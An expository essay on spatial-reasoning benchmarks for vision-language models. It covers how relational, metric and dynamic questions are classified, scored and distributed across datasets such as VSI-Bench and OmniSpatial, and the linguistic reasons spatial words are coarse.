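# Relational questions in spatial benchmarks for language models: why they dominate, whether they are easier, and what they miss

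## Three kinds of question about the same scene

Spatial reasoning is the ability to work out where things are, how large they are, how they are positioned relative to one another, and how all of that changes when something moves. Researchers have built many tests of it for language models, partly because robots that run on these models will need it. Most of these tests concern relations that everyday language has a word for, such as "on", "next to" and "behind". Far fewer concern distances, sizes, speeds, or how a scene looks after something in it has moved. A common explanation is that language models are good at expressing relations, which would suggest that questions about relations are easier. Testing that idea requires care, because researchers classify questions differently and score the answers on different scales.

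### Models, benchmarks and a desk

A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A vision-language model also takes pictures or video. *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A vision encoder cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting module translates those lists into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model writes its answer from the picture and question together. According to the paper, the patches reach the language model as one long row, and the conversion preserves fine information about depth and distance poorly.

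A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule, so different models' scores can be compared. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which many later researchers build on. It has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Most of the questions come from templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills with the names of objects in the room.

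Suppose a photograph shows a desk with an open laptop in the middle, a mug to its left, and a chair facing the screen. The photographer stood behind the chair.

"Is the mug to the left of the laptop?" is a relational question because the answer depends on whether a named relation holds. "Which is closer to the mug, the laptop or the chair?" is also relational because it requires comparing objects. "How far is the mug from the laptop, in centimetres?" is a metric question because the answer is a quantity. "Is the mug within 40 cm of the laptop?" is also metric, even though the answer is yes or no, because answering it reliably requires estimating the distance. "If I slide the mug behind the laptop's screen, will someone in the chair still see it?" is a dynamic question because the answer depends on a movement.

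These definitions are close to those in the survey literature. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2026) includes both qualitative relations (left of, above, behind) and comparative ones (closer to, larger than) among relational tasks, and reserves "metric" for estimates of quantities such as distance and size. Yang and colleagues, however, also use "relational reasoning" for judgements of distance and size, such as working out the size of nearby objects from the knowledge that a drinks can is about 12 cm tall. Readers therefore have to check whether a "relational reasoning" score includes estimates of quantities.

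Dynamic questions come in two forms. In the first, the model sees the movement, as when a video shows a hand pushing the mug across the desk and the model has to say how far it went. In the second, the movement is only described, as with the sliding mug above, where the model gets a still photograph and has to work out the result. Mallahnezhad and colleagues separate these two forms and ask designers of such tasks to state whether an object moves, the camera moves, or the change is hypothetical. Observed movement requires a model to track an object from frame to frame, while imagined movement requires it to transform a scene it has seen only once. *Spatial-DISE* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) tests imagined movement in one task by showing someone folding and punching a sheet of paper, and the model has to pick out how the sheet looks unfolded.

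A question about a video can still be static. In VSI-Bench, the camera moves through a room but the furniture doesn't, so "how far is the sofa from the stove?" is as static as it would be with a floor plan. Some ordinary words, such as "onto", imply movement. A photograph can show that the mug is on the desk, but not that somebody put it onto the desk.

The three kinds can also overlap. "How fast did the mug slide?" is about movement, but its answer is a quantity. OpenBench, the benchmark in *From Indoor to Open World* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), puts such questions in a "kinematic" tier for speed and displacement, separate from its relational tier and its metric tier for static quantities such as distance. Yet it sorts questions about the camera's own movement by the form of the answer, and puts them in the relational tier when the answer is a word rather than a number.

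### Three distinctions from cognitive science

Surveys of the field often replace this list of kinds with either-or distinctions that psychologists and cognitive scientists developed for humans. Liu and colleagues use three. Information is qualitative when it consists of categories ("the keys are on the table") and quantitative when it is a measurement ("the table is 75 cm high"). A task is static if the scene stays as it is and dynamic if the solver must change it mentally. A question is intrinsic if it concerns the parts of one object ("the chair's back is above its seat") and extrinsic if it concerns the arrangement of several objects, such as the table and the lamp.

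On this scheme, the mug-and-laptop question is qualitative, static and between objects. The distance question differs only in being quantitative, and the sliding-mug question only in being dynamic. The scheme can also separate tasks that a list of three kinds groups together. Imagining paper being folded and imagining a walk round a room are both dynamic, but the first concerns one object and the second many.

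Liu and colleagues reduce the eight combinations of three either-or distinctions to five categories, which they use to sort existing benchmarks. None of the five combines quantities with movement, so a question about the mug's speed fits none of them. In OpenBench, it would belong to the kinematic tier.

The within/between and static/dynamic pairs come from a classification by the psychologists Nora Newcombe and Thomas Shipley, which the 2013 meta-analysis *The malleability of spatial skills* applied to studies of spatial training. Huang and colleagues built their benchmark on the same grid. How well the grid fits even the human mind is less certain. In *The developmental trajectories of spatial skills in middle childhood*, Hodgkiss, Gilligan‐Lee and colleagues (2021) gave five spatial tasks to 184 children aged 6 to 11. Within-object skills improved more between the ages of 6 and 8, and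 between-object skills more between 8 and 10, as one would expect of two separate abilities. Static and dynamic skills did not differ significantly in how they developed, partly because they are hard to separate, since a child must take in a shape before rotating it. *Revisiting Spatial Thinking Typologies in Solid- and Fluid-Earth Geosciences*, by McNeal, Sabatini and Shipley himself, lists "limited empirical support" for the two-by-two division among the problems facing research that uses it.

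The labels are adequate for describing tasks, but they do not establish that static and dynamic questions draw on different abilities in a person, let alone in a model.

### When "in front of" has two correct answers

Suppose the photographer takes a second picture from the far side of the desk, showing the back of the laptop's lid, and somebody has meanwhile put the mug between the lid and the camera. The question "Is the mug in front of the laptop?" now has two correct answers. From the camera's position, the mug is in front because it is nearer than the laptop. Relative to the laptop's own front, the side with the screen, the mug is behind. The two answers use different frames of reference, the viewpoint or set of axes from which one judges a relation.

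*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this ambiguity using three frames of reference distinguished by the linguist Stephen Levinson. A relative frame uses a viewer's position, an intrinsic frame uses the object's own front and back, and an absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north and south. In one scene, a ball lies near a car while a woman looks on. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of it from the woman's, and to the right of it from the car's own. English speakers tend to adopt the camera's view when none is specified. To remove the ambiguity, three of the four versions of each question open with a phrase such as "From the camera's viewpoint", and the fourth leaves the frame open.

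Training data for robots have the same problem. Mallahnezhad and colleagues cite a case from the dataset RoboSpatial in which a bowl is in front of a car from a third-person view but behind it from an egocentric view (the observer's own position). If the question doesn't name the frame of reference and the answer key stores only one of these answers, the other will be marked wrong even though it is defensible.

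The same problem arises with objects that have no front, such as a mug. In English, a pen on the side of the mug nearest the speaker is in front of it, as if the mug faced the speaker. Lee and colleagues note that Hausa speakers treat the object as facing the same way they do, and by that convention the pen is behind the mug.

Even once the frame of reference is settled, benchmark designers have to decide where one direction ends and the next begins. Lee and colleagues accept a relation anywhere within the half-circle centred on its direction, so an object can be both behind and to the right. In one set of VSI-Bench questions, an object counts as behind a person only if the person would have to turn at least 135 degrees to face it. If the person would have to turn 100 degrees to the right, the object can be called "behind" under the half-circle rule but only "right" in those VSI-Bench questions.

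Metric questions avoid most of this, because the distance between the mug and the laptop is the same from either side of the desk. They do need a convention for where to measure from, and Yang and colleagues include one in the question by asking for the distance from the closest point of each object.

### Perspective-taking, which has no settled place

Perspective-taking means answering from a viewpoint other than the one in the picture. For example, a model is shown the photograph from the far side of the desk and asked, "If I am sitting in the chair, is the mug on my left?" Nothing in the scene moves, and the answer is a plain relational word, but the model has to work out how the scene looks from the chair.

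Many authors call a question dynamic if it requires that imagined change of position. Liu and colleagues give the example "If I'm sitting on the sofa, what's the object on my right?" Hodgkiss and colleagues likewise count children's perspective-taking as a dynamic, between-object skill. *SAT* (2024), a set of simulated training questions for models, groups adopting another's viewpoint with moving oneself and tracking moving objects as dynamic skills, and *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also counts "tracking shifting perspectives" as dynamic.

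Mallahnezhad and colleagues, by contrast, describe perspective questions as a variation on relational ones, although they concede that answering them requires manipulating a representation, not just reading off a relation. Wu and colleagues place relative direction in their relational tier and have no tier for changes of viewpoint. *Scaling and Beyond* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts "perspective" under relational reasoning and "perspective changes" under reasoning about transformations.

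Other papers separate perspective-taking from relational questions without calling it a kind of movement. *OmniSpatial* (2025) lists perspective-taking and dynamic reasoning as separate categories. Yang and colleagues split spatial reasoning into relational reasoning and converting between a self-centred view and a map-like one. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) defines spatial relations as the questions that need no imagined change of viewpoint. The text-only tests in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) group perspective changes with mental rotation, separately from problems in which a model must combine statements such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C".

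There is a good case for each choice. The relative-direction questions in VSI-Bench all begin with the reader standing by one object and facing another. They are dynamic under the scheme of Liu and colleagues, but relational if sorted by the form of the answer. The choice therefore affects any figure for the share of relational questions in the field, or for how well models do on them.

### Posing the question and scoring the answer

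Benchmarks mostly use one of two formats, multiple-choice or numerical. The relative-direction questions in VSI-Bench are multiple-choice and have three difficulty levels: easy questions offer left or right, medium ones add "back", and hard ones offer four quadrants, from front-left to back-right. In a numerical question, the model gives a number, such as the distance between two objects in metres or the length of an object's longest side in centimetres.

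Multiple-choice tests are usually scored by accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing. Chance is 50% with two options, 33% with three, and 25% with four. On a test with equal numbers of the three grades of relative-direction question, random guessing would average about 36%.

Huang and colleagues tested 32 vision-language models on Spatial-DISE in 2025. The models averaged 28.4%, while human participants scored 76.8% and guessing yields 25%. If test-takers solve some questions and guess blindly on the rest, these scores correspond to solving fewer than 5% of the questions for the models and about 69% for the humans.

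If the answer key contains "left" more often than "right", a model can beat random guessing without looking at the scene by always choosing "left". Yang and colleagues therefore report a second baseline, the score from giving the most frequent answer to every question of a given type.

Numerical answers need another measure, because almost no estimate of a distance will match the key exactly. Yang and colleagues introduced mean relative accuracy for the purpose. It starts from the relative error, the gap between the model's answer and the true value as a fraction of the true value. It then checks that error against ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five points, and the score is the share of the ten that the error falls below:

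$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta \in \{0.50,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}} \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y} < 1-\theta\right)$$

Here $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, and each $1-\theta$ is one of the tolerances. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

If the true distance is 2.0 m and the model answers 2.24 m, the error is 0.24/2.0, or 12%. The ten tolerances run from 50% down to 5% in steps of 5 percentage points. The error is below all of them except 10% and 5%, so the answer scores 0.8. An answer of 3.0 m or 1.0 m would score 0, because its error of exactly 50% is not below even the loosest tolerance.

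That 0.8 is not comparable to an accuracy of 80%, though tables of results print both as numbers out of 100. An accuracy of 80% means that the model answered four out of every five questions correctly, whereas a model can have a mean relative accuracy of 0.8 without getting any answer exactly right, if every estimate is about 12% off. A score of 0.5 could come from a model whose every estimate is 28% off, or from one that is exactly right half the time and wildly wrong the rest.

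The two scales also differ in what a model can score by guessing. Yang and colleagues treat random guessing as inapplicable to numerical questions, since there are no listed options to choose from. A model that answers without looking at the scene can still score points, depending on how much the true values vary. For example, if the distance in question is 1.7, 2.2 and 3.0 m in three rooms, a model that always answers "2 metres" scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, an average of 0.67. If the distances varied more, the same answer would score far lower on average.

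The tolerances are also a choice. Mallahnezhad and colleagues point out that some researchers count a numerical answer as correct if it lies within 25% of the truth, and that a looser threshold by itself makes a model look more accurate. The answer of 2.24 m is correct under the 25% rule but not under a 10% rule.

Turning the metric question into multiple choice makes the score depend on the spacing of the options, so the difficulty remains. If the true distance is 2.0 m, a model that estimates 2.24 m will choose correctly from 0.8, 2.0, 3.5 and 6.0 m. Offered 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 m, it will choose 2.2 m and earn nothing. Yang and colleagues generated such options for their numerical questions and redrew any that were too close together.

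## What the existing benchmarks ask, counted

Almost every published spatial benchmark contains relational questions. When researchers pooled 223,083 spatial questions from 30 datasets, relational and counting questions outnumbered the other kinds. Relational questions dominate in that sense, but they are not the majority in every benchmark. VSI-Bench has roughly as many metric questions as relational ones, and some newer benchmarks are balanced across kinds by design. Questions that ask for a measured movement, such as a speed, are rare in every count.

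### Which benchmarks have which kinds of question

Liu and colleagues make the most explicit case that relational questions predominate. Their survey sorts datasets by five categories:

- the structure of one unchanging object, meaning the arrangement of its parts
- static relations between objects, expressed in words ("the lamp is behind the sofa")
- static quantities, such as the height of a table
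- transformations of one object, such as folding a flat net into a cube
- changes of viewpoint or position among several objects

They also grade the reasoning each dataset requires in each category. At level 1, a model can read the answer directly from the scene, as when it counts chairs. Level 2 takes one inference, such as that a building stands behind some trees. Level 3 takes a chain of inferences, such as working out from "A is below B" and "B is to the left of C" that C is above and to the right of A. Level 4 adds planning, common sense or abstract rules, such as those for folding a cube.

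The survey concludes that benchmarks concentrate on static relations between objects, which Liu and colleagues attribute to language being well suited to expressing them. Their overview table has 38 rows, and a count of its entries gives these totals:

| Category | Rows that include it | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of one object | 26 | 3 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
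| Static relations between objects | 36 | 1 | 17 | 18 | 0 |
| Static quantities | 29 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Transformations of one object | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Changes of viewpoint or position | 26 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 14 |

Every row includes static relations except Q-Spatial Bench, which covers only widths, heights and distances, and Text2Shape, a collection for generating 3D shapes from descriptions. Quantities appear in 29 rows, and changes of viewpoint or position in 26. Only Super-CLEVR-3D, Multi3DRefer and Cap3D have neither quantities nor changes of any kind. Relational questions are therefore nearly universal, but there is no sign in the table that they displace other kinds.

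Liu and colleagues write in their survey that benchmarks treat quantities "almost exclusively" at a superficial level, but their own grades only partly support this. Of the 29 rows with quantitative tasks, 14 have them only at level 1, where the task is mostly counting objects, while seven, including VSI-Bench and Q-Spatial Bench, reach level 3 or 4. Changes of viewpoint or position get the highest grades, with 14 of 26 rows at level 4. No row has static relations at level 4. The grades reflect the surveyors' judgement of how much reasoning a question takes, not how often models get it wrong.

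The table also records only whether a dataset includes a category, so a dataset with one distance question in a hundred gets the same entry as one with fifty. Some rows, such as the training set Spatial-MLLM-120k, are not tests. SpatialEval and LAMM have two rows each.

The categories are also broad. "Quantities" includes counting and apparently some comparisons made in words. The text-only collection bAbI has a level 3 entry for quantities, presumably because one of its tasks states which objects are bigger and asks whether one fits inside another. The category for changes includes perspective-taking, in which nothing moves. No category covers measured speed, and the 38 rows do not include STI-Bench, which asks about speed and displacement in videos.

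### A comparison with a column for measured motion

Wu and colleagues compare their OpenBench with twelve earlier benchmarks in a table that includes a column for measured motion. All twelve have relational questions. Six also ask for static quantities (SpatialRGPT-Bench, Open3D-VQA, CA-VQA, Ego3D-Bench, VSI-Bench and STI-Bench), and of these only STI-Bench asks for quantities of motion. The table lists the other six as relational only: OmniSpatial, SpatialBench, SPAR-Bench, All-Angles-Bench, MMSI-Bench and SpaCE-10.

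At least three of those last six entries are doubtful. According to *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), SPAR-Bench covers depth and distance as well as relations. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), which uses a reduced version of SPAR-Bench, describes 20 tasks. Eleven are multiple-choice, one has its own measure for changes of view, and the other eight must be scored some other way, as questions with numerical answers would be.

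MMSI-Bench has 1,000 questions, each involving several images, divided into eleven tasks. The size of each task can be worked out from the accuracies in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, because an accuracy is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. For example, one model's 48.44% on measurement is 31 out of 64, and almost all the other models' measurement scores also fit 64 questions. This method gives 522 questions about positions, 64 about measurement, 66 about appearance, 74 about the camera's motion, 76 about objects' motion and 198 that take several steps, which add up to exactly 1,000.

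OmniSpatial has 346 questions on analysing motion, which *Holistic Evaluation* classifies as partly a matter of metric measurement.

Wu and colleagues may have applied a stricter rule. They list no source of measured distances for SPAR-Bench, MMSI-Bench or OmniSpatial, so their crosses may mean only that the quantities weren't reliably measured. If SPAR-Bench and MMSI-Bench count, eight of the twelve benchmarks ask for static quantities, though MMSI-Bench counts only if its measurement questions require estimates and not just comparisons. OmniSpatial could be a second benchmark with measured motion. With these additions, the three kinds of question stay in the same order, but the gap between relational and static metric questions narrows.

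Researchers who introduce a benchmark have a reason to stress the gaps in earlier ones, so their descriptions of the field should be read with caution. Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) write in *SPATIALAB* that most earlier benchmarks focus on elementary tasks such as binary spatial relations, and they list VSI-Bench and OmniSpatial among their examples. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialScore*, describe earlier tests as mostly superficial questions about which objects are present or roughly where they are. *Metric-Bench* (2026) goes further and claims that existing benchmarks support only coarse relative judgements. VSI-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, is a counterexample because it asks for distances in metres and floor areas in square metres.

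*Metric-Bench* has stronger support for its claim that benchmarks mostly rely on multiple choice or comparison because recovering three-dimensional measurements from a flat image is an ill-posed problem. The overview in *SpatialScore* lists thirteen earlier benchmarks. Ten use multiple choice, and only four accept open answers: Q-Spatial Bench, VSI-Bench, RoboSpatial-Home and MIRAGE. SPAR-Bench may be a fifth, since eight of its tasks are scored in other ways. So a benchmark can include distances and sizes without requiring a model to produce a number.

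### How many questions of each kind

The benchmarks differ far more in the proportion of each kind of question than in which kinds they include. At one extreme, all 3,640 questions in EmbSpatial-Bench concern spatial relations as someone inside the scene would see them. CV-Bench, which turns older computer-vision tasks into questions, also has no metric or movement questions. According to *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026), 1,438 CV-Bench questions concern relations or counting, and 1,200 concern which object is nearer to the camera or to another object. At the other extreme, all 271 questions in Q-Spatial Bench are about measurements.

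Between these extremes, the shares depend on where one puts questions that require another viewpoint. For OmniSpatial, the accuracies in *Holistic Evaluation* imply 420 questions on dynamic reasoning, 561 on perspective-taking, 300 on interaction with surroundings (such as traffic and navigation) and 252 on complex logic. For VSI-Bench, *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (2026) gives a share for each task. *Seeking in Space* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 994 questions about scanned rooms that a model has to explore actively. The table combines these figures with the MMSI-Bench counts above. It separates relational questions that require a change of viewpoint from those that do not, and gives percentages of each benchmark's questions:

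| Benchmark | Questions | Relations, no change of viewpoint | Relations, another viewpoint | Quantities | Movement | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial-Bench | 3,640 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VSI-Bench | 5,156 | 15 | 22 | 38 | 0 | 25 |
| MMSI-Bench | 1,000 | 0 | 52 | 6 | 15 | 26 |
| OmniSpatial | 1,533 | 7 | 30 | some of the movement questions | 27 | 36 |
| *Seeking in Space* | 994 | 28 | 38 | 25 | 0 | 9 |

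In VSI-Bench, the metric questions ask for object sizes (21% of all questions), distances between objects (15%) and room sizes (3%). The relational questions ask which object is closest to another (15%) or in which direction an object lies for someone standing at a given spot (22%). The remaining quarter covers counting, the order in which objects appear in the video, and route planning. Metric and relational questions are about equally common if the direction questions count as relational, but metric questions are more than twice as common if the direction questions count as dynamic.

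These VSI-Bench shares are approximate. The accuracies in *Holistic Evaluation* imply 710 questions about relative distance (13.8% of the total), 618 about order of appearance (12.0%) and 194 about routes (3.8%). *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* gives 14.5%, 10.9% and 2.7%.

In MMSI-Bench, the 522 questions about positions ask how cameras, objects and regions lie relative to one another across several pictures. *Holistic Evaluation* classifies all of them as perspective-taking. For OmniSpatial, the 7% are the 102 questions posed from the camera's viewpoint, which mainly concern relative positions, counts and similar features within one image. It is therefore odd to call OmniSpatial a relational benchmark unless perspective-taking counts as relational, and even then relational questions make up little more than a third of it.

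*Seeking in Space*, from November 2026, still has more relational questions than metric ones. It has 248 questions about absolute distance and 279 about relative distance. Of the relative-distance questions, 96 ask for the closest object, 98 for the farthest, and 85 for a comparison of two objects. Another 209 questions ask for a direction relative to the starting position, and 170 ask the model to take another perspective.

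Other designers have fixed the proportions. Wu and colleagues built OpenBench from nine tasks with nearly 1,000 questions each, with three tasks for each of its relational, static metric and kinematic tiers, so each tier makes up about a third of the 8,736 questions. Wasi and colleagues required at least 200 questions in each of six categories, and their relative-positioning category has 212 of the 1,400. These proportions reflect the designers' decisions, so adding them to a count of the field would reveal nothing about what researchers ask when they have no quota to fill.

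### What a pool of 30 datasets contains

The survey in *SITE* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a better indication of the overall proportions because it counted individual questions. It collected the validation and test questions of 22 image datasets and 8 video datasets. Some were spatial benchmarks, such as VSI-Bench and 3DSRBench, and others were general tests of visual question answering in which only some questions concern space.

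Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to derive six categories from the datasets' own labels. From datasets with such labels, they kept the questions labelled as spatial. They then used GPT-4o to classify the remaining questions as spatial or not, and to assign each spatial one to a category. This left 223,083 questions, 206,887 from image datasets and 16,196 from video datasets.

Two of the six categories dominate the pool. One is spatial relationships, including nearness, containment, occlusion and directions such as left and above, and the other is counting objects or checking whether they exist. Few questions combine several views of a scene. Wang and colleagues also classified the questions by schemes from cognitive science, such as static versus dynamic, and found that very few required a change of perspective, since most were only about the scene as the camera shows it.

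This seems to conflict with the survey by Liu and colleagues, in which 26 of 38 rows include changes of viewpoint or position. Both can be true, because many datasets may each include only a few such questions. The two surveys also cover different collections. Several viewpoint benchmarks, such as ViewSpatial-Bench and MindCube, appear in Liu and colleagues' table but not among the 30 datasets.

The pool is biased towards large datasets. VSI-Bench, with about 5,000 questions, can account for at most about 2% of the total, even though researchers have used it far more than its size suggests. The pool also cannot show how rare metric questions are, because none of its six categories is for measurement. A question about a distance in metres could fall under "3D information", along with questions about depth order and which shape a flat net folds into. Movement prediction and navigation also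 share a category, but 93% of the questions come from image datasets, which cannot show movement unless they include sequences of images.

Wang and colleagues sampled the pool evenly across the six categories for their own benchmark, so it does not keep these proportions. They also wrote two new kinds of question from Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos that show the same activity from the participant's viewpoint and from outside. In one, a model matches a first-person picture to the third-person picture of the same moment. In the other, it uses frames from one viewpoint to put shuffled frames from the other in order.

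### The line from bAbI and CLEVR

The relational format predates vision-language models. bAbI, a set of small text-only tasks from the mid-2010s, includes two that later tests closely resemble. Task 17 describes the relative positions of some coloured shapes and asks, for example, whether one is to the right of another. Task 19 describes which rooms lie north, south, east or west of others and asks for the route from one room to another.

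CLEVR (2017) used such questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. GQA (2019) used them about photographs, drawing on structured descriptions of what each photograph contains. Among text-only benchmarks, SpartQA (2021) used geometric rules to generate both scene descriptions and the questions about them, and StepGame (2022) required models to combine a chain of stated relations. Visual Spatial Reasoning (2023) pairs photographs with sentences about the position of objects, and the model judges whether each sentence is true.

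Wang and colleagues describe CLEVR, GQA and Visual Spatial Reasoning as generally limited to simple tasks, such as verifying a stated relation between two objects. *SPACENUM* (2026) similarly describes early benchmarks as testing relations such as left and right or above and below, and more recent ones as adding metric and geometric reasoning.

bAbI, SpartQA and StepGame are similar in form, while some other benchmarks reuse existing questions or annotations. SITE takes 6,943 of its 8,068 questions (86%) from existing datasets, including CLEVR, GQA and Visual Spatial Reasoning. *SpatialScore*, by Wu, Huang and colleagues, draws on 23 datasets, and only 1,091 of its 5,025 questions are new.

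*SpatialChain* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model's written reasoning about a picture is faithful. Its questions use GQA's annotations, where "left of" and "right of" dominate, so these relations also dominate its training and test questions, even though a test of faithful reasoning does not need to favour them.

Reusing existing datasets limits which questions a benchmark can include. GQA, for example, has relations between objects but no distances in metres, so a designer who wants metric questions has to turn to datasets with 3D measurements. The proportions can still differ from those in the source, as the even sampling in SITE shows.

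### Movement in the newest benchmarks

Since 2025, several benchmarks have specialised in moving scenes, and *Pros4D* (2026) tests a model on four of them. Dyn-Bench covers relations between objects, between an object and the scene, and between the camera and an object, including relative motion and changes in occlusion. VLM4D has 1,816 questions about real and synthetic videos, covering movement from place to place, rotation, counting over time, and events that never happened. R4D-Bench has questions about marked regions of the scene. Only STI-Bench focuses on quantities, such as dimensions, displacement and speed.

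Adding movement does not necessarily make a test less relational. One sample question in SITE is "In which direction does the yellow cylinder move?" The answer depends on movement, but the model still chooses among phrases about position, such as "down and to the left".

Some benchmarks also lack questions about the result of an imagined action. *SpaceCast-Bench* reviews eight benchmarks, including EmbSpatial-Bench, SPAR-Bench, MMSI-Bench and VSI-Bench, and finds that all of them test scenes as they are, never how relations would change after an intervention. Outside those eight, SAT's training and test questions include predicting the consequences of an action, and STARE includes folding cubes.

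Even fewer questions are about measured movement. STI-Bench has 2,064 questions in eight tasks, all multiple-choice, and only some concern motion. OpenBench has nearly 1,000 questions each on displacement, speed and the observer's own movement, which together outnumber all the questions in STI-Bench.

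## What language can say about space, and how models do on text alone

Liu and colleagues argue that relational questions are so common both because language is well suited to them and because current vision-language models are good at matching phrases such as "behind the sofa" to pictures. They also regard relational tests as a necessary first step, in which a model learns to understand a static scene.

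This explanation combines the claim that training on language makes models good at relations with the claim that researchers wrote relational tests because models were good at relations. Either claim could be true without the other.

There is little evidence that researchers chose relational questions to suit models' strengths. bAbI and CLEVR asked such questions in the 2010s, before the models in question existed. Researchers also often write benchmarks to expose weaknesses, and a test that every model passes is of little use for that. Language could still explain the format more directly, because a relational question has a short answer that a program can check, whatever models are good at. The cost of producing answer keys may matter too.

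The claim about models is easier to test. The reasoning is that because language has handy words for relations, a system trained on language will judge them well. Liu and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt this. In their account, a model learns that "left of" tends to occur between words such as "cube" and "circle" without learning the geometry, and it tends to complete familiar pairings, such as a cup on a table, instead of checking the scene. Such a model would speak fluently about relations and usually place the cup correctly, but it would be wrong when the cup was under the table.

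### A small stock of coarse words

In his 1983 essay *How Language Structures Space*, Leonard Talmy argued that prepositions and similar words, a small set that rarely gains new members, each pick out a few features of a scene and ignore the rest. "Across" ignores size, for example, so an ant can walk across a palm and a bus can drive across a country. *How Space Structures Language* builds on Talmy's point with the conjecture that language conveys space successfully to the extent that language and thought simplify it in the same way. If that is right, words should be good at conveying a rough layout and poor at conveying details that people perceive but don't put into words.

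Barbara Landau and Ray Jackendoff estimated in a 1993 article on "what" and "where" in language that English has roughly 80 spatial prepositions but something like 10,000 names for kinds of object. The prepositions also divide distance coarsely, into inside, touching, near and far, so a speaker needs other means to be more precise. A mug 5 cm from a laptop is "near" it, and so is one 40 cm away.

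Landau and Jackendoff suggested two compatible causes. Languages may strip out geometric detail, and the mind may represent places more coarsely than objects. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn had argued in 1987 that human vision computes two kinds of spatial relation. Categorical relations are classes such as above, left of and touching, while coordinate relations are metric distances and positions. He proposed that the left half of the brain is better at categorical relations and the right half at coordinate ones. In later experiments, he and his colleagues showed people a dot and a line, and asked either whether the dot was above the line or whether it was within a few millimetres of it. The two halves differed in speed as he had predicted, although the right half's advantage faded with practice.

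It matters more here that there are two sorts of spatial information than where the brain handles them. Someone reaching for a mug uses its distance quite precisely but may have no idea what it is in centimetres. Prepositions correspond to the categorical sort, so a text that describes a room in ordinary words omits most of what a person in the room used to move around in it.

### What relations settle and what they leave open

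Suppose someone sitting at a desk says that the mug on it is left of the laptop and the laptop is left of the lamp. The mug must then be left of the lamp, because "left of", from one fixed viewpoint, orders objects along a line. If $x$ is an object's position from left to right, then $x_{\text{mug}} < x_{\text{laptop}}$ and $x_{\text{laptop}} < x_{\text{lamp}}$ imply $x_{\text{mug}} < x_{\text{lamp}}$. The inference works for a chain of any length.

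"Left of" is guaranteed to be transitive only from a fixed viewpoint. At a round dinner table, each guest has a neighbour on her own left, but following these neighbours around the table leads back to the first guest, who is not to the left of herself.

"Near" doesn't chain even from a single viewpoint. If the mug is near the laptop and the laptop is near the lamp, the mug may or may not be near the lamp. Exact distances do not entirely cure this. Any three points obey the rule

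$$|d_{ab} - d_{bc}| \le d_{ac} \le d_{ab} + d_{bc}$$

where $d_{ab}$ is the distance from $a$ to $b$, and so on. If the mug is 40 cm from the laptop and the laptop is 30 cm from the lamp, the mug and the lamp are between 10 and 70 cm apart. If "near" means within 50 cm, the answer could go either way. Knowing that the three stand in a straight line in that order settles it at 70 cm, so a bare relation can complete what the distances leave open.

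Whether a hand fits between the mug and the laptop is harder to answer from a verbal description. "The mug is left of the laptop" is true whether the gap is 2 cm or 40 cm, and adding the left-right order of every other object in the room still doesn't give its width. Size comparisons can help, but only if they include the hand. "The gap is wider than the book, and the book is wider than my hand" gives the answer because someone has already held the book against both the gap and the hand.

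Artificial intelligence researchers have turned this kind of reasoning into formal systems called qualitative calculi. *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning* (Cohn and Renz, 2008) describes how they work. The designer chooses a small set of base relations such that any two things stand in exactly one of them. For each pair of base relations, a composition table then lists every relation that $x$ might have to $z$ if $x$ has the first relation to $y$ and $y$ has the second to $z$. If there are several possibilities, the calculus keeps them all.

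The best-known spatial example, the Region Connection Calculus with eight relations (RCC-8), covers contact and containment. Two regions can be apart, touch at the edge, overlap in part or coincide. One can also lie within the other, with or without reaching its edge, and since either region can be the inner one, that makes four more. A few entries from its composition table show how much the amount of information varies:

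| Relation of x to y | Relation of y to z | Possible relations of x to z |
|---|---|---|
| within, clear of the edge | apart | 1 of 8 (apart) |
| within, reaching the edge | within, reaching the edge | 2 of 8 (within, reaching the edge or not) |
| touching | touching | 6 of 8 (all except lying within the other, clear of the edge) |
| apart | apart | 8 of 8 |

Containment chains nearly as well as "left of", whereas contact says little, and being apart says nothing at all.

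Space also has more than one dimension, so methods that work well for time can fail. The computer scientist James Allen listed 13 ways in which two stretches of time can relate, such as before, overlapping and during. Cohn and Renz consider applying his relations to flat regions by comparing their extents first from left to right and then from front to back. Suppose a stool stands in the crook of an L-shaped desk. Seen from above, the stool's extent falls within the desk's in both directions, so both comparisons put the stool inside the desk, even though it is beside the desk.

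### The poverty conjecture

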